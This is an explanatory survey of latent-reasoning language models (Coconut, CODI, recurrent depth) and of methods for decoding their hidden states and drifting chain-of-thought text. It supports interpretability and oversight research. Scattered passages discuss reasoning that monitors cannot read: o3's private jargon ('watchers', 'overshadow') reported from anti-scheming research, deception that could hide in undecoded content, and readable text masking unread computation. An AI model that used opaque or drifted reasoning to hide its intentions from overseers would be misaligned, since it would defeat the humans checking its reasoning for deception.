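# Decoding meaning from latent reasoning and drifting chain-of-thought text

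## Latent reasoning, drifting text and what it means to decode them

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, and people read those steps to learn how a model reached its answer. This works only if the reasoning is in words and the words have their usual meanings. Some models do their intermediate reasoning in long lists of numbers that never become words. Others still write words, but their wording has drifted into a private jargon. Decoding means trying to turn either kind of reasoning into content that a person can read. Anyone who does this also needs a way to tell whether the translation is right.

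### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model that much of this research still relies on, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each input token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier positions and computes a new vector at every position. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or activations.

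After the final layer, the model uses the last hidden state to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write these probabilities as softmax(Whₜ), where hₜ is the last hidden state at position t and W is the output matrix. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

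A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, gives an example in a September 2026 article. Someone asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and product is 21. The model writes 5 and 5, computes a product of 25, goes back, and writes 3 and 7. Each written token becomes input for everything that follows, so the text serves as a scratch pad and also lets the model do more computation.

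At each layer, later positions can attend to the hidden states of earlier positions, so information moves forward through hidden states as well as words. But a result computed in the top layer can return to the first layer only as a token, which reduces all the numbers in the hidden state to one choice from the vocabulary.

### Feeding a hidden state back: Coconut

Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, removed that bottleneck with Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that lets the model skip the conversion into words. They argue that most tokens in a written chain of thought make the text fluent and contribute little to the reasoning, while a few critical tokens require a lot of computation.

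Suppose the model has just read an arithmetic question, followed by a special marker that switches it into latent mode. The top layer produces a hidden state at the marker's position. An ordinary model would multiply this hidden state by the output matrix, choose a token, perhaps "24", and use the embedding of "24" as its next input. Coconut uses the hidden state itself as the next input. The network then produces another hidden state, which becomes the following input, and so on until a closing marker returns the model to ordinary writing. Each hidden state fed back this way is a latent thought, and a model that does some or all of its intermediate reasoning with latent thoughts is a latent reasoning model.

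A latent thought need not lie near the embedding of any token. It could resemble "24" strongly and "16" weakly, and it could also hold something that no token in the vocabulary represents. A researcher can still multiply it by the output matrix to see which tokens it most resembles. This is called vocabulary projection, and it is the simplest decoding tool, although the model itself never performs it on a latent thought.

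A network that has only ever received token embeddings as input has to learn to work with these vectors. Hao and colleagues teach it through a curriculum that replaces written steps with latent thoughts one stage at a time. One of their sample problems shows how this goes. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again at 4 inches, and each cut costs $100; how much does he pay per year? The reference solution has four steps:

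- 4 − 2 = 2 (inches of growth between cuts)
- 2 / 0.5 = 4 (months between cuts)
- 12 / 4 = 3 (cuts per year)
- 100 × 3 = 300 (dollars per year)

In the first stage, the model learns to write all four equations and then the answer. In the second, two latent thoughts replace the first equation, and the model learns to write the other three. In the next two stages, four latent thoughts replace two equations, then six replace three. The final stage keeps the six latent thoughts and removes any remaining written steps, so the model goes from the question through six vectors directly to "300". For logic puzzles, the researchers use one latent thought per step and six stages.

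Training penalises the model only for errors in the text that comes after the latent thoughts. As Hao and colleagues stress, this objective encourages a latent thought to help predict later text rather than to compress the step it replaced. The two vectors that replaced "4 − 2 = 2" may therefore encode a 2, or something else that helps equally well.

Much of Coconut's accuracy comes from its staged training curriculum. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-2 with Coconut answered 34.1% of test problems correctly. The same architecture without the staged training managed 14.4%, no better than the 16.5% of a model trained on questions and answers alone. A model that wrote its steps in words reached 42.9%. The researchers fixed the number of latent thoughts before running the trained model, but a classifier that decided when to stop worked about as well.

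### Learning from a model that writes its steps: CODI

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the same kind of model with a different method, self-distillation. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Here, a single network serves as both teacher and student, with different inputs in each role.

As teacher, the network receives the question and the correct written steps, and learns to predict the steps and the answer. As student, it receives the question alone, produces six latent thoughts, and learns to predict the answer. A further training term ties the two together at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", which immediately precedes the answer. At that colon, in every layer, training pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's. The total loss is a weighted sum:

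L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · L(alignment)

L(alignment) is the absolute difference between the two hidden states, averaged over layers, and it adjusts only the student's side. The rationale is that a network that has read the written steps has a different hidden state at the colon from one that hasn't. Shen and colleagues argue that the steps act on that state approximately as a shift, which the student has to produce without the text.

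With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 44.1% when GPT-2 wrote out its steps. Accuracy fell to 24.5% without the alignment term, and to 31.7% when the last written step was left in the teacher's input. CODI normally deletes that step because the model could otherwise copy the answer from it at the colon. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, so the vector that enters the model is not exactly the one that came out.

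CODI compares teacher and student only after the latent thoughts end, so its training doesn't specify what each latent thought should contain. The same is true of Coconut, which is why the contents of latent thoughts are an empirical question. Both methods learn from human-readable steps, which gives some reason to expect the latent thoughts to contain something like steps, but neither method provides a mapping from latent thoughts to their meanings.

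### Recurrent depth

In Coconut and CODI, every latent thought takes up a position in the sequence, as a word would. Looped transformers, whose design is called recurrent depth, instead repeat computation within a single token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type with 3.5 billion parameters. A two-layer prelude converts the input tokens into vectors. A four-layer core block takes those vectors and a state that starts as random noise, and computes a new state. The core repeats this step as many times as the user chooses, each time using the prelude's output and the latest state. A two-layer coda then turns the last state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 passes through the core, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers but stores weights for only eight.

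*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares these approaches by how much context they use, meaning the stretch of text a model can attend to. Written reasoning uses more context as it gets longer, and latent thoughts use more as their number grows, but looping over layers uses none.

Raschka notes that the looped model from Geiping and colleagues can still write out a chain of thought, with additional computation before each word. A looped model can therefore produce readable reasoning text while computing, for each token, dozens of intermediate states that nobody has read. This concern may already apply to a deployed system, since The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, although OpenAI had not confirmed it when Raschka wrote.

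### Why reasoning text can drift

A person may not be able to follow a model's reasoning even when it is written as text, because of how developers train reasoning models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) contrasts two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce reference solutions token by token, so it penalizes any departure from their wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model writes its own reasoning, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

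Write x for the question, z for the reasoning text and y for the correct answer. What RLVR maximises is the probability that the model arrives at y, whatever it wrote on the way:

π(y | x) = the sum, over all possible texts z, of π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the reasoning text z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. The formula uses z only as a variable to sum over, so two texts that lead to the correct answer equally reliably earn the same reward, even if one is plain English and the other is gibberish. The formula also has no term that pushes the wording away from English. Earlier training gives the model a habit of writing like a person, and RLVR in this pure form does nothing to maintain that habit. Language drift is the movement of the reasoning text away from ordinary human usage during training.

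Sullivan and Koller give an example from a small Llama model trained with RLVR on school arithmetic. The problem is to find the cost of grooming John's newly adopted dog when the groomer charges $100 and new customers get 30% off. The model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracts $30, and gets a "total cost of the dog after the discount" of $70. It then correctly gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. The phrase "cost of the dog" has come to mean the cost of grooming it, so a reader who takes the words literally misunderstands the reasoning even though every number is right. This could be clumsy shorthand from a weak model, and one example can't settle whether it is.

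Larger models have produced stranger examples. The news site The Decoder, covering Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers" and "overshadow" with its own meanings. Sullivan and Koller also reprint a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, in which "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear among stray quotation marks. The dog sentence makes sense after one substitution, but it is not obvious what a translation of the GPT-5 fragment would look like.

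### The test problems

Most research on latent thoughts uses three sets of problems with known step-by-step solutions. Researchers call each solution a gold reasoning trace and check decodings against it.

GSM8k-Aug consists of grade-school word problems like the one about John's lawn. It expands the training set of an earlier collection, GSM8k, to about 385,000 problems using GPT-4, and reduces the solutions to equations. Models are tested on the original GSM8k problems. Because a problem often has several valid solutions, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) adds alternatives, giving each problem between one and ten gold traces.

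PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, so general knowledge doesn't help. A PrOntoQA problem lists some two dozen statements such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus" and asks whether a claim is true or false. In one problem, Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses and lorpuses are floral, so the claim that Stella is not floral is false. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created, asks which of two categories an individual belongs to, such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, so he is a lempus. Only one of the two options can be reached from Tom, and the other statements form side branches meant to make the model search.

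The table gives the make-up of the three sets, together with the accuracies that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for versions of GPT-2 Small.

| | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Numerical answer | True or false | One of two categories |
| Steps in the solution | 1 to 8 | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Training problems | 385,620 | 9,000 | 17,886 |
| Test problems | 1,319 | 800 | 500 |
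| Accuracy, answer only | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, written steps | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy, Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy, CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on either logic dataset, and a model that answers without intermediate reasoning already scores far higher. Intermediate reasoning makes the clearest difference in arithmetic. Coconut was trained on the written solutions and the answer-only model was not, so Coconut's higher score on ProsQA (98.0%) could come from that training rather than from its latent thoughts.

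### Three standards for a decoding

A decoding can be readable, identify content that the model uses, or include everything important. A study may establish one of these properties but provide little evidence for the others. A problem that Shen and colleagues work through with CODI shows how the properties differ. Walt walked 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday to Wednesday. The task is to find how far he walked on Wednesday. The gold trace is 4 × 6 = 24, then 4 + 24 = 28, then 41 − 28 = 13. CODI produces six latent thoughts and answers 13.

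A decoding is readable only if a person can understand its content. Shen and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the hidden states. The best-matching token was "24" at the marker that opens latent mode, "28" for the second, fourth and sixth latent thoughts, and punctuation for the remaining three. Anyone who knows the problem will recognize 24 as Tuesday's mileage and 28 as the two-day total, but the reader supplies those meanings, because the projection gave only the numerals. The close matches for the second thought also included 32 and 24.

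Even a fluent account of a model's reasoning can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, giving a readable, coherent-looking argument each time. The two arguments cannot both give sound reasons for the answer.

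So the decoded content must also contribute to the answer. In Walt's case, the network might not use the 28. Subtracting 4 and then 24 from 41 also gives 13, and a network that did this might still carry a 28 as a leftover from its training. Finding out requires an intervention. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, overwrite one latent thought with zeros and check whether the final answer changes. If it does, the vector mattered, though possibly because of something other than the 28. If it doesn't, we learn little about Walt's case, because a 28 appears in three places and the overwrite would remove only one.

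A sharper experiment would use activation patching, replacing the hidden states at all three places with the corresponding ones from a problem in which the two-day total is 30, to see whether the answer changes from 13 to 11. This would test a specific prediction of the decoding, whereas zeroing tests only whether removing the states disrupts the computation.

The requirement also applies to written reasoning. Sullivan and Koller gave their models reasoning text of similar length from a different problem, and on average the probability of the original answer dropped for every model. The models were therefore using the text as a whole, though this does not show which words affected the answer. For latent thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat use as a precondition, because if a model gives the same answer with its latent thoughts cut off, the answer cannot depend on their contents.

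Completeness is harder to establish. Suppose the 24 and the 28 are both readable and in use. The same vectors might also hold a rival interpretation in which Walt walked six miles more on Tuesday. This interpretation leads to 10, then 14, then an answer of 27, but is discarded at the end. The decoding "24, 28" would then be true but omit half of the reasoning. That hardly matters for a sum, but it matters a great deal when someone is checking the reasoning for signs of deception, since the omitted half may contain them.

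Shen and colleagues turned CODI's decoded numbers into written chains of thought, such as "20, 7, 27", and trained GPT-2 to write them before answering. GPT-2 reached 34.0%, or 35.7% when the chains included the arithmetic operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that CODI learns more from its training than the decoded numbers convey. That is plausible, but the gap of eight to ten points could have another cause, because a network that has to write bare numerals as tokens differs from CODI in more than the content of its steps.

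What counts as important depends on what the reader needs to know. A workable test is whether someone who has only the decoding can predict what the model will do, including when the problem changes. For example, if Walt's total were 50 miles, the decoded steps would imply an answer of 22. Passing such tests makes a serious omission less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a tool that finds nothing more in a vector may be unable to detect what is there.

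## Reading latent thoughts with vocabulary projections and probes

The formula for vocabulary projection, which finds the tokens that a latent thought most resembles, is

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the hidden state, W is the model's output matrix, and LN is the normalisation step that rescales the hidden state before the model chooses a token. A token scores high when its row of W points in a similar direction to the rescaled hidden state. Researchers usually read only the five or ten most probable tokens.

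*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses hₜ for the hidden state the model computes at a latent step and g(hₜ) for the vector it feeds back. The projection takes hₜ as input, so for CODI it shows what the vector resembled before the small two-layer network altered it.

Researchers also apply the formula to hidden states from earlier layers, and often call this the logit lens. This requires the extra assumption that those layers store information in the same format as the last one.

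### From single examples to a worked problem

Early evidence consisted mostly of examples. Hao and colleagues projected one latent thought from one arithmetic problem onto the vocabulary. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent thoughts and also looked at which earlier tokens each one attended to, which often included the operands of the decoded result. Across all the problems that CODI answered correctly, the correct intermediate result was among the five closest tokens 97.1% of the time when the solution had one such result, 83.9% when it had two and 75.0% when it had three.

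Examples are still a common form of evidence. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, supports its claim that latent thoughts are readable with decoded numbers, such as 80 and 160 from a problem about sheep and 33 and 495 from one about dance classes. These numbers match the reference solutions, but a few examples can't show how often the projection yields nothing useful.

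Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the first large test. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. How long does she spend on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend? The researchers were looking for the gold trace, which is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut, built on GPT-2 Small, feeds back six latent thoughts, numbered 0 to 5. The researchers also project state 6, the hidden state that the model computes from thought 5.

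| Position | Closest token | Match with the gold trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sign that precedes an answer | 3 and 10 in second and third place |
| 1 | 30 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 2 | End-of-text marker | – |
| 3 | Sign that precedes an answer | 5 and 8 in second and third place |
| 4 | 40 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 5 | Sign that precedes an answer | 30 in second place |
| 6 | 70 | Result of 30 + 40 |

The operands of each multiplication appear one position before its result, and the model answers 70. The table is easy to read as a worked solution, but that reading requires supplying the multiplication and addition signs and ignoring the other tokens on each list (position 1 also has 20 and 300 in its top ten).

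### Whether the model needs its latent thoughts

Before decoding anything at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the latent thoughts affect the answer. They inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five latent thoughts, and compared the resulting answer with the one the model gives after all six. They recorded when the two answers first matched and when the answer stopped changing.

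On arithmetic, Coconut with GPT-2 Small settled on its answer after 69% of its latent thoughts on average, and CODI after 54%. On the logic puzzles, every latent reasoning model trained for the study settled after 0 to 4%. In nearly every case, the model already had its final answer before the first latent thought. Models that wrote out their steps settled on an answer to the same puzzles after 47 to 98% of the steps.

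An unchanged answer might hide a change in confidence, so the researchers also measured the probability of the final answer. On the logic puzzles, it stayed close to 1 however many latent thoughts the model had. They also replaced each latent thought with the average latent thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. This changed accuracy on the logic puzzles by at most 0.2 percentage points. With GPT-2 Small, accuracy on arithmetic fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model about ten times larger, it fell by 5.8 and 25.0 points.

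Coconut's lead over the answer-only model on ProsQA may therefore come from its training on written solutions. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer directly, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. A control token selects the mode, so all three modes use the same weights and training data.

| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic: direct | Arithmetic: latent | Arithmetic: written | ProsQA: direct | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
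|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

On ProsQA, latent thoughts do not improve accuracy over direct answers from the same model. The three-mode Coconut model with GPT-2 Small scores 94.2% when it answers directly, compared with 76.0% for the answer-only model, so the gain comes from the training. This weakens the claim that latent thoughts solve these puzzles by searching several paths in parallel. Later experiments tested that claim with matched controls.

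PrOntoQA may not require logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem in the dataset can be solved by moving, at each fork, to the category with the most onward links. For example, if Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and vumpuses belong to two further categories while lorpuses belong to one, the correct next step is vumpus. A model could apply this rule by counting how often each word occurs in the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not show that any model does this, but the possibility makes the dataset a poor test of reasoning.

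The arithmetic columns are harder to interpret. Latent thoughts change accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with direct answers, yet the models trained only for latent reasoning lose up to 31.5 points when averages replace their latent thoughts. Both results can hold because a model also trained to answer directly may have learned another way to reach the answer. Latent thoughts therefore matter for arithmetic in particular trained models, not in the method generally. The decoding experiments below cover only arithmetic and use the models trained only for latent reasoning.

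### Searching for a known solution

To go beyond individual examples, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search that looks for a complete gold trace among the ten closest tokens at each position. For Carmen's puzzles, the search starts from the answer, 70, and finds its operands, 30 and 40, at earlier positions (1 and 4). It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. A trace counts as found only if every step is there and operands always come before their results. The search ignores the arithmetic signs.

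The researchers ran two versions of it on 1,194 test problems. The strict version requires every operand to appear in the projections. The looser version also accepts numbers from the question as operands, because the model can attend directly to the question and doesn't need to copy 10 and 3 into a latent thought.

For problems answered correctly, the looser search found at least one gold trace 93% of the time for Coconut with GPT-2 Small, and 65 to 71% for the other three models. Under the strict version, the rates were 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 Small and 8 to 17% for the others. Most of the models evidently store results but not the operands, which are already in the question.

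In one CODI example, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, yogurts cost $5 for 4, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The projections contain both intermediate results, 60 (yogurts eaten) and 15 (packs of four), and the answer is 75. The strict search still fails because the 2, the 30, the 4 and the 5 are missing from the latent thoughts. The looser figure seems the fairer measure of whether the model follows the expected steps, but its search is easier to satisfy. A two-step problem has only one intermediate result, and the search succeeds if that number appears anywhere in six or seven lists of ten.

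As a baseline, the researchers ran the same search for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2 to 8% of the time, which rules out the possibility that a list of ten tokens per position could fit almost any solution. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, however, because a trace from another problem usually has different operands and a different answer. A harder test would use a wrong solution built from the numbers in the same question, such as one that adds where it should multiply.

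The problems that the models got wrong come closer to that test. The looser search still found a correct trace in 24 to 36% of them. In one, Bailey gets an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The gold trace is 5 × 8 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40. Its projections contain 40 and 100, and 60 comes sixth on the list at the answer position, so the search finds a correct trace even though the model used another calculation and got the wrong answer. A person looking at the lists would notice that 140 is far more prominent, but the search checks for the gold trace without comparing it with other interpretations.

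The gap between right and wrong answers is also partly due to the procedure, which first checks whether the correct answer is among the ten closest tokens at the answer position. Problems answered correctly pass automatically, but about half of those answered incorrectly fail this check before the search examines any latent thoughts.

Longer solutions are harder to find. For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, the looser search succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI with GPT-2 Small, the figures were 85% and 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity to maintain long traces. But the models answered these five-step problems correctly, and for most of them the projections don't reveal how.

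### What a single token leaves out

Some failures have ordinary explanations. In one problem, a farm grows 120 watermelons and 30% are ready to harvest. The gold trace computes 120 × 30/100, but the projections contain 30 and not 100, so the search fails even though the 30 very likely stands for 30%. In another problem, the gold trace adds three numbers in two steps, but Coconut adds them all at once, so the intermediate sum never appears. In a third, the missing result is 21, but the projections contain 210 and 2100.

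Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from these cases that their percentages are a lower bound on what is decodable. That is reasonable for these failures, but their method is also lenient in some ways. Vocabulary projection can only return single tokens, so when a number spans several tokens, the search accepts the first non-zero one. For example, a 5 counts as a match for 0.5. Some of the reported matches could therefore be coincidences.

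Arithmetic signs are missing for a less obvious reason. Plus and minus are single tokens, so the projection could show them, but they rarely appear among the closest tokens. Shen and colleagues suggest that the layers carry out the operation without representing the sign separately. This fits the evidence but has not been tested directly. Without the signs, a reader can guess that 6, 3 and 18 are a multiplication, but 2, 2 and 4 could be a sum or a product.

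The ten-token cut-off omits more information for some models than for others. For three of the four models, the ten closest tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. For CODI with Llama-3.2-1B, it takes about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share, so the top-ten list shows much less of what that model's latent thoughts resemble.

Researchers can also compare latent thoughts with the model's internal representations of written reasoning steps, rather than projecting them onto the vocabulary. This comparison can detect content that no single token expresses, but it requires a written solution. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues combine it with interventions and conclude that latent vectors hold compressed but faithful versions of the reasoning steps.

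### Finding a trace without the answer key

Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method, forward chaining, that works without a gold trace, because a monitor who already had the correct solution would have little need to decode anything. The method uses the projections to generate possible steps and tests them by editing the question.

One example uses CODI with Llama-3.2-1B on a problem about medals. Ali has won 22 medals, and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the total is 390. At latent thought 2, the closest whole number is 17. The method assumes that 17 is the result of a step and searches for combinations of available numbers that produce it. It finds two, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5.

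The method chooses between candidates using three counterfactual prompts for each. Each prompt changes one number that the candidate depends on, to test whether the decoded number changes as the candidate predicts.

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Number decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

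The candidate 5 + 22 − 10 passes one of its three tests. The candidate 22 − 5 doesn't involve the 10, so its third test changes the 22 to 21 instead. The decoded number becomes 16, as predicted, and 22 − 5 passes all three tests. The same procedure confirms 22 + 17 = 39 at latent thought 4 and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. The method then works back from the answer and assembles the steps into a trace.

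This is better evidence than a match with a gold trace because the interpretation has to predict numbers that nobody has seen yet. The researchers tried it on 460 problems in which every number is unique and fits in one token. For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, they found a verified trace in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three.

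The medals problem suggests that 84%, the middle estimate, is the most trustworthy of these figures, though it describes the most readable of the four models. With a threshold of one, the false candidate 5 + 22 − 10 would have counted as verified. A threshold of three excludes it, but also rejects true steps whenever the model gets an edited question wrong. The final multiplication passed only two of its three tests, so the whole trace fails at this strictest setting despite being right.

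Moving Coconut from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.2-1B lowered the share of verified traces by up to 49 points. For CODI, changing the base model shifted the share by at most 8 points. Coconut with Llama is also the model that lost only 5.8 points when averages replaced its latent thoughts. It may have few readable steps because it makes little use of its latent thoughts, not because it is larger.

For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, verified traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers than for right ones. The absence of a verified trace could therefore serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable, even for someone who isn't interested in the reasoning steps.

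Forward chaining works only when there is a small, known set of operations, each step has a single definite result, and at least one number behind each step appears in the question. The values must also differ from one another, which rules out puzzles where every step ends in "true" or "false". Because the tests edit the question, they show that a latent thought tracks the result of a step. They do not show that the answer depends on the tracked number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim this. Showing it requires changing the latent thought itself, as in the patching experiments on CODI.

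### Tuned lenses on CODI

A tuned lens tries to make earlier layers readable by correcting for differences in format. For each layer it learns a small linear translation, with a matrix A and a vector b, and applies this before the projection:

p = softmax(W · LN(A · h + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities match those from the model's last layer. The evidence on CODI is mixed and comes from informal experiments with a Llama-3.2-1B version.

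In one test problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each current member recruits 2 more people. The correct answer is 24, since the 8 members recruit 16 more. Ordinary projection showed the intermediate results, 8 and 16, in the latent thoughts. A tuned lens trained on 500 arithmetic problems also showed a 10 at latent thoughts 1, 3 and 5, which the experimenter took to be the final answer. Adding 2 to 8 gives 10, so the lens may have revealed a mistake in the model's reasoning, or it may have introduced the 10 itself. This example isn't enough to tell which. Over a larger set of problems, the final answer appeared most often at latent thoughts 2 and 4, which doesn't match the pattern in the example.

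Lenses trained on CODI's latent thoughts did worse than the one trained on ordinary text, and their output depended heavily on which latent thoughts they were trained on. A lens trained on the odd-numbered thoughts returned numbers at nearly every position, including the one before latent reasoning begins. A lens trained on the even-numbered thoughts returned mostly words and line breaks. If a lens returns numbers at every position, a number in its output is weak evidence about what the vector there encodes. Ordinary projection has no trained parts, so it avoids this problem.

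*Latent Reasoning Sprint #3* applied ordinary and tuned lenses to the differences between pairs of latent thoughts and found no clear pattern. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* found that the direction along which CODI's latent thoughts vary most correlates strongly with the token that ends the reasoning. The largest differences between latent thoughts may therefore concern when to stop, while the numbers in the problem may account for smaller ones. So far, tuned lenses have provided hints about CODI but have not reliably revealed anything that ordinary projection misses.

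### Linear probes on a task with known states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a hidden state, using examples where they know the right value. It doesn't use the vocabulary, so it can find information stored in a form that doesn't resemble any word. But researchers have to decide in advance what to look for.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied probes to a task designed so that every intermediate value is known. The input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each between 1 and 49. The model must compute a running state:

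s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. If the inputs are 6, 9 and 4, the second state is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the third is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, the answer. Each update is one hop, so this is a two-hop problem. Liang and Pan call the 5 the bridge state, and a model that works step by step has to form it.

They trained a very small, three-layer transformer on this task using CODI's method and six latent thoughts. Each probe is a 50 × 256 matrix. Multiplying it by a hidden state of 256 numbers gives 50 scores, one for each possible state, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They trained a separate probe for every combination of position, depth in the network and target quantity, for a total of 896 probes for sequences of length seven. They used only problems the model had answered correctly and measured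 accuracy on examples the probe had not seen.

On two-hop problems, the probes decoded the bridge state almost perfectly at all six latent thoughts. Vocabulary projection also recovered it, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Part of this gap may come from averaging the projection over all layers, including early ones where the bridge state has not yet formed. The last input, x₃, was absent from the latent thoughts but became readable at the position just before the answer, where probe accuracy was about 85%. The model seems to prepare the bridge state in its latent thoughts, take the last input directly from the question, and combine them at the end.

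Liang and Pan also tested whether the model used the bridge state that probes could read. They swapped in hidden states from a problem with the same last input but a different bridge state. At the marker that opens latent mode, the swap changed the answer to the other problem's answer 90% of the time. By the fifth latent thought, it did so only 0.5% of the time, even though the probes could still read the bridge state there with near-perfect accuracy. The later latent thoughts therefore hold a correct number that has almost no influence on the answer, which the probe's output does not show.

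Less of the computation is readable in problems with more hops. On three-hop problems, both intermediate states were usually readable, although in some training runs only the second was. With four or more hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, was readable in the latent thoughts. In a five-hop problem, s₄ was readable in the early latent thoughts and s₅ towards the end, but s₂ and s₃ were missing. The same pattern appeared in problems with up to 31 hops. Varying the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20 or adding layers made no consistent difference.

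The arithmetic partly explains this apparent failure to reason step by step. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 sends 3, 8, 13 and seven other states all to 30, so it no longer matters which of the ten states the model was in. Any input that shares a factor with 50 merges states in this way, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The last few inputs therefore determine most of the answer, and a model with limited capacity can neglect the early ones with little loss of accuracy.

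When the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no input merges states, and the answer depends on the whole list. Liang and Pan found that the late intermediate states were then missing from the latent thoughts. On lists of up to 32 tokens, CODI's accuracy was only 8 to 9% with the prime divisors 41, 43 and 47, compared with 44% for 50 and 91% for 48. A model that wrote out its steps reached 100% for 41. CODI had mostly failed to learn the task with prime divisors, so the missing states are not evidence of a hidden, unreadable procedure.

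The researchers repeated the study with arbitrary lookup tables instead of multiplication and directly controlled how many tables merged states. The traces again went from complete on short problems to late fragments on long ones, and long problems had no late trace when no table merged states. The merging explanation therefore holds beyond multiplication. It also suggests that how much of a latent computation is readable depends on the task as well as the model, so a high decoding rate on short school problems may not carry over to longer ones.

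### Huginn and recurrent depth

Results are weaker for Huginn, the recurrent-depth model from Geiping and colleagues. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results as the model passed a hidden state through its four core layers 16 times. They used problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and instructed the model to give only the answer.

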